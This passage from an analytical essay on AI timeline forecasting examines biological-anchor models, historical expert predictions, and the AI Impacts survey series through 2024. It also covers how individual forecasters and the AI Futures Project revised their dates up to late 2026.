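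One reply to these critics is that the computation available for answering questions is limited. A developer pays for training once but pays for every long answer, and beyond some length an answer costs more than hiring a person. On this view, reasoning models gave the field a one-time gain of perhaps two years but did not change the long-run trend.

Both sides are partly right. Cotra's model has no term for the computation an AI uses when answering, so it missed a source of progress that helped bring the date forward. But the new AI models build on the old ones, and nobody has had to abandon training compute as a measure, which Yudkowsky's Go example suggested they would. His more general reasoning has held up better. He argued that dates before 2050 were likely because either existing methods would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or someone would find better ones, and so far the first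 seems to be happening.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky argued that the median of thirty years had done harm by shaping which research Open Philanthropy would fund. A researcher who replied agreed that thirty years was a fair summary of the organisation's view around 2020, but doubted that it had much effect on grants for technical work, since funders and researchers mostly prefer to plan for the case where AI comes soon. The researcher considered the method a bad way to predict timelines, but better than any other that had been tried. He thought its dates were too late mainly because Cotra left out AI's contribution to AI research, which Davidson later added. The measurements support a different explanation for the years up to 2025, because AI did little of the research then and effective compute still grew three times as fast as expected.

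The same researcher thought the weakest step was assuming that the efficiency gap between human and natural designs is roughly the same in different fields. Using the brain as a guide requires this assumption, because otherwise comparing cameras with eyes, for example, would not help in comparing computers with brains. He knew of one eight-page document that tested the assumption, and wanted more examples and a check on whether the gap had been constant in the past.

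### The requirement, which nobody can check yet

Crox and Alexander checked how fast effective compute grew, but they could not check how much of it human-level AI requires, because no one has built such a system. At the measured growth rate, human-level AI would arrive in 2032 if it requires 10³⁵ operations, in 2029 if it requires 10³², and in 2035 if it requires 10³⁸.

Only the low end of the range has been tested. Multiplying GPT-3's 10²³ operations by six years of measured growth gives about 10²⁹ for 2026, in terms of 2020 algorithms, which is 100,000 times the lifetime anchor. Grok 4 used 500 times that anchor in 2025, even without counting better algorithms, and it was not transformative. Matching a human education with one lifetime's worth of computation evidently requires better methods than today's.

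Alexander also rules out the short-horizon anchor, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. Here he confuses two meanings of "horizon". METR measures how long a task takes a person, whereas Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs before it gets useful feedback. Language models get feedback at every word for most of their training, yet they have learned to do tasks that take people hours. If anything, that makes short-horizon training look more promising than it did in 2020, although reinforcement learning on longer tasks has also contributed.

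In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms but thought the method could still show which dates were too early or too late to be plausible. This more modest use is better suited to anchors that differ by seventeen orders of magnitude. But the late bound still depends on how fast training compute grows. The evolution anchor is eighteen orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Compute would take 32 years to grow that much at 3.6 times a year and fewer than 18 at 10.7 times a year, though no developer could afford to sustain the faster rate for that long.

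Even the arrival of human-level AI might not settle the dispute. If it came in 2032, after steady growth to about 10³⁵ effective operations, Cotra's middle anchors would look accurate. But researchers can measure effective compute only for abilities that models already have, because they find the gain from better algorithms by reproducing an old result with less compute. And if human-level AI came that year through a method nobody used in 2026, the date would match the corrected model, but Yudkowsky's objection to the model would still be right.

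## Surveys and collected predictions before and after 2017

Readers can check each assumption in a calculated forecast such as Bostrom's or Cotra's. Most people who have predicted a date for human-level AI showed no calculation, so the only way to assess their predictions is to collect many of them and look for patterns.

### Predictions from 1950 to 2012

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI. Armstrong took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the 50% year if the forecaster gave probabilities. He used the date unchanged if it was only for superintelligence or only for something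 short of human level.

The experts often disagreed by fifty years or more. The most common choice was 16 to 25 years ahead, with 21 of the 62 expert predictions. Several forecasts described earlier fit this pattern. Good's guess, made in 1962, was 16 years ahead, the midpoint of Vinge's range was 24 years ahead, and Legg's 2028 was 17 years ahead in 2011. A cynical explanation is that such a date makes the forecaster's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the clustering only weak evidence of bias. Someone who honestly believes that AI is feasible but not close would also tend to choose a date about twenty years away.

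They found no support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. For 55 predictions, they could estimate when the forecaster would die, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of that time.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, and concluded that expertise added nothing. AI Impacts later traced this match to a spreadsheet error, so the comparison is no longer good evidence against experts. There is still reason to distrust experts on this question, because people become good at judgements they make repeatedly and get quick feedback on. The only feedback on predictions of human-level AI so far has come when the predicted date passed without it.

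The paper separately criticizes forecasts that it labels "Moore's law hence AI", with Bostrom's 1998 paper as an example. People are fairly good at predicting how long a job will take if it needs only money and hard work. Moore's law is an extreme case of this, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a steady curve. New ideas are much harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a famous problem. A hardware trend can therefore predict when AI will arrive only if AI requires no new ideas, and many forecasters never argued for that assumption. The criticism is a little unfair to Bostrom, who did argue that neuroscientists would supply the ideas.

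### Why the median kept moving later

In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on timelines for Open Philanthropy. He looked at Grace's combined chart of individual predictions and survey results, and estimated by eye that the median had moved later by about one year per calendar year. Human-level AI had stayed between 10 and 50 years away in these predictions. He thought people might choose this range when they have no idea, because less than ten years seems too soon if nobody can see how to build the machine, and more than fifty seems overconfident unless there is a specific obstacle.

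The chart can't show how many people changed their minds, because different people made the predictions at different times. In a second review, Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. If each group expected AI in a few decades, the median would move later whenever a new group replaced an old one, even if nobody revised a prediction.

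I. J. Good revised his forecast over time. Muehlhauser found a 1959 report in which Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means about 1979, with a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1970 he was predicting an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 15 years later than the central date of his 1959 guess.

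Some famous early predictions are less reliable evidence. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings, unstructured problems or dealing with others in person. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had many other errors, including giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

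In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The median answer was therefore between 1992 and 2022. Muehlhauser knew of no other survey on the question until 2005, and he thought that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The collected predictions for most of this period therefore come from the minority who still wanted to name a date.

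Grace worried about this kind of selection too, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to work on it, and predictions that it will come soon are more likely to be published. The forecasters also had different events in mind. Muehlhauser's precise definition shows how much a looser one can leave open. It requires a machine to match the median worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after at most six months' training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Changing any of these numbers could change the predicted date, and hardly any forecaster had specified them.

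Moore's law affected these judgements indirectly. Muehlhauser noticed that simple hardware extrapolations and expert opinion both pointed to roughly the middle of the century. He gave the extrapolations very little weight, partly because most AI scientists he had talked to thought software was the main obstacle. He added that the experts had probably known about Moravec's and Kurzweil's calculations for years. If those calculations influenced the experts, the two estimates are not independent evidence. His own 70% confidence interval ran from 10 to 120 years.

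### What the expert surveys found

A survey can avoid some of these problems by choosing people systematically and asking them all the same question. Muehlhauser thought only one survey of AI scientists before 2016 had done so. In that survey, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050, but the average was 2072 because some people gave very late dates. Müller and Bostrom also report, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a repost of their paper from the previous decade, that experts across all their samples expected superintelligence less than thirty years after machines reached that level.

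AI Impacts has since asked one set of questions in four surveys. In 2016 it surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second survey, which put almost identical questions to authors from the same conferences from June to August 2022. A different team had run a survey in 2019 but reworded many of the questions, so its results don't fit into the series. In October 2023, AI Impacts widened the sample to six conferences and journals for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. An article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the fourth survey's main results.

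| Survey | Sample | Event | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | The 100 most-cited AI scientists | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors from two conferences | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors from two conferences | The same | 2059 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | The same | 2047 |
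| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 authors from six conferences and journals | The same | 2042 |

The median moved only two years earlier between 2016 and 2022. It then moved twelve years earlier in about fourteen months, and another five in the fourteen months after that. The 2022 survey ended a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next one came after both ChatGPT and GPT-4. The wider sample may explain part of the twelve-year change, but it can't explain the five-year change, because AI Impacts used the same six conferences and journals in 2023 and 2024.

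The turning point for published AI researchers therefore came after mid-2022, not in 2017. Six years of remarkable results, including the transformer and GPT-3, had barely changed their median answer by then.

The surveys also have a selection problem. In 2024 AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, some of which it removed because it had invited those people by mistake. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' researchers think the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at these conferences. People at those companies see new models first, so their views could be better informed, but they could also be more affected by their employers' enthusiasm. Either way, the median in the table mostly reflects the views of other people. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, a long delay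 when the median moves by several years at each survey.

As the predicted dates moved closer, the researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked some participants when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. Participants asked about occupations gave much later dates in every survey, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on LessWrong.

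| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, they can do every occupation too. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the difference is so large. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of the job hardest to automate, or of employers who would refuse to automate it. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers.

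Each column is useful for measuring change, because the wording of the questions stayed the same, but neither can be taken as the true opinion of the field. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved two years earlier and the date for occupations moved almost thirty years later, which is further evidence against 2017 as a general turning point. After 2022, both dates moved earlier. AI Impacts summed up the change between 2022 and 2023 as one to five decades, depending on the question.

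*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists these wording effects and the selection of optimists among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Their strength, according to the review, is that repeated surveys can show how experts react to events such as the release of GPT-3. Researchers' answers to the AI Impacts questions hardly changed after that release.

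Wording can also mislead people who read the results. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a regular panel of AI experts called LEAP. One question asked panel members to predict which description of AI in 2030 their fellow members would choose as the best match. On average, they expected 23% to choose the rapid-progress scenario. The institute first reported this as the experts' probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report after a reader objected, as a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes.

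### People who changed their minds, and why

Some people changed their forecasts years before the surveys shifted, and their explanations are more informative than a survey median. In December 2017, the investor Peter McCluskey published a long essay about hardware and timelines on his blog, Bayesian Investor. The essay is sometimes cited as a sign of the change, though its method is closer to Moravec's than to anything new.

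McCluskey started from estimates of the brain's computing power between 10¹⁶ and 10²² operations per second, which would have cost between $1,000 and $1 billion an hour in 2015. He guessed that organisations would pay for human-level AI once it cost between $100,000 and $1 million an hour. With values near the middle of both ranges, human-equivalent hardware was already affordable in 2017. He then added time for developers to bring an AI to the level of a five-year-old child, which he thought would take one to three years of human-equivalent computing and between tens and thousands of attempts. He expected this to take 10 to 30 years, and so thought human-level AI would most likely arrive in the mid to late 2030s.

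He expected the standard version of Moore's law to reach a physical limit in 2021 or 2022, but he thought computation for neural networks would keep getting cheaper, by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years. That was a good forecast, since the doubling times Epoch AI has measured since then imply a factor of ten every six to eight years. His training estimate also looks reasonable. At 10¹⁹ operations per second, one attempt would take 3 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶ operations, and xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4.

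Bayesian Investor gives no earlier date that McCluskey was abandoning, so the essay is not evidence that anyone's timeline changed in 2017. He ended up with a wider range of dates than he had expected when he started writing. He mentioned that Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence that better algorithms matter a great deal. McCluskey disagreed, because he thought researchers could have found the same method by trial and error with the knowledge of 2015 and the hardware of 2020. Disputes like this one, over what an AI result meant, became the usual kind of argument about timelines.

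In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that superhuman AI might plausibly be thousands of years away. Aaronson writes in *On being wrong about AI* that his view changed sharply during the pandemic, when he saw evidence that a revolution in generative AI was coming. He then took a two-year position at OpenAI to work on AI safety. He doesn't credit Yudkowsky with foreseeing what happened. In his account, Yudkowsky expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI, and neither of them expected that simply making neural networks larger would work so well.

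His explanation of the mistake applies to many predictions of a late arrival. He had said "thousands of years" to express total uncertainty, because he knew of no trend that reliably led to human-level AI. But in practice he had assumed that little would change, and had demanded evidence only from people who predicted a dramatic change. Someone who is truly uncertain by a factor of a thousand should also give some probability to the next ten years.

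Other researchers described similar surprises in the comments. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, wrote that the theory of 2010 had seemed to rule out such progress with any known method. Ernest Davis, an AI researcher known for his work on common sense, had not seen the boom coming in 2010, 2016 or even 2019. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, had long thought that Kurzweil based some of his predictions on little more than the assumption that things follow exponential curves. But Kurzweil's record was better than his own, and over the years Norvig had come to lean towards Kurzweil's side. Norvig is unusual in crediting a forecaster who relied on hardware curves, although he was impressed by how the predictions had turned out, not by the argument for them.

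Daniel Kokotajlo adopted a short timeline for AGI before most forecasters did. In 2021 he published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, and in late 2022 he argued that AGI would follow in 2027. His reasoning was that the chatbots in his story could already do much of an AI laboratory's work. He struggled to name an important ability they would still lack by 2026, except controlling robots in messy surroundings, which he didn't think AI would need in order to speed up research.

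Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster, moved his predicted dates earlier after the release of ChatGPT. The dialogues he had got from GPT-3 were often incoherent, but ChatGPT convinced him that the underlying model had been much better than he realised and that he had not known how to prompt it. He called this a stronger reason to change his mind than almost anything else he had seen from a language model. One person who discussed it with him disagreed, keeping a median between 2032 and 2042 and concluding only that AI had become more dangerous.

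Barnett's explanation may partly account for the delay in the surveys. GPT-3 came out in 2020, but using it well took skill that most researchers in other parts of AI had little reason to acquire. ChatGPT let people see what language models could do without that skill.

None of these people gave news about chips as the reason for an earlier date. The announcements in 2015 and 2016 that Moore's law was ending should have led anyone relying on a hardware forecast to expect AI later. In 2022, answers to the question about tasks showed no such delay. Answers to the question about occupations did, but nothing connects that change to hardware, and better AI could have hidden an effect of the hardware news on either set of answers. The move towards earlier dates is easier to explain, because it followed demonstrations of what models could do, first among people who studied them closely and then,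 after 2022, among researchers generally.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Timelines have since moved both earlier and later, as shown by the frequent forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Kokotajlo. In April 2025 the group and Scott Alexander released AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept the title because he still considered 2027 the most likely year, and other members of the team had later medians.

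Over the rest of 2025, the group moved its forecasts later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had, mainly because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the speed in the scenario.

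| Published | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Eli Lifland) |
| August 2026 | AI researcher better than the best human teams | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | AI researcher better than the best human teams | 2027 (all the authors) |

The August forecasts appeared in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which described the group's timelines as only slightly shorter than before. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

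The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the probability of this for November 2026 had been less than 4%.

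They then made new forecasts. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median was February 2027. When they also required the runs to match a smaller acceleration in May, the dates were later, because AI abilities grew more slowly in those runs.

These methods agree partly because they share much of their evidence. Several depend on figures that Anthropic reported about itself, and METR based its estimate on a single company. The observation seemed almost impossible under the model, so either or both may be at least partly wrong. Lifland and colleagues trusted the observation and adjusted the model, but admitted they had not worked out why the model failed. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, most of the reason for moving the date disappears. They published quickly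 because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned of possible errors. Still, the change was large even for people who had thought about short timelines for years, and they had moved their dates later when the evidence from 2025 supported doing so.

### How far forecasts differed in late 2026

Most other groups expected human-level AI later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported median dates of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from its superforecasters for AI that is better than a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. These dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The two answers imply a probability of only about 40% by 2050, so the panel's unconditional median would be later than 2050. Portfolio notes that the institute's typical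 expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can enter a prediction and revise it as often as they like. In July 2026 the site's forecasters expected "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a fixed list of tests, in August 2028, and the first general AI in October 2032. The date for weakly general AI was later than it had been in August 2025, although AI had improved a great deal in the meantime. The question stays open until someone runs the tests, so its date can slip even if forecasters haven't become more sceptical of AI.

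A newer poll by the technology site Cybernews gave much earlier dates than the academic surveys. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which puts the median between 2029 and 2031. But 52.4% thought reaching AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

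The Cybernews sample was small, and its definition was much easier to satisfy than AI Impacts' definition, which required machines to beat people at every task. Nobody can tell from these two results how much of the difference between 2042 and about 2030 comes from the definition, the choice of respondents, or two more years of progress. AI Impacts would have to repeat its survey to find out.

Few surveys ask about superintelligence directly. In the Cybernews poll, 5.9% of respondents thought it already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% in more than 25 years. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the time between AI taking over its own development and superintelligence to be much shorter than the thirty years in Müller and Bostrom's survey. In early 2026, the project reported Kokotajlo's median time from fully automated coding to superintelligence as about one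 year and Lifland's as about two.
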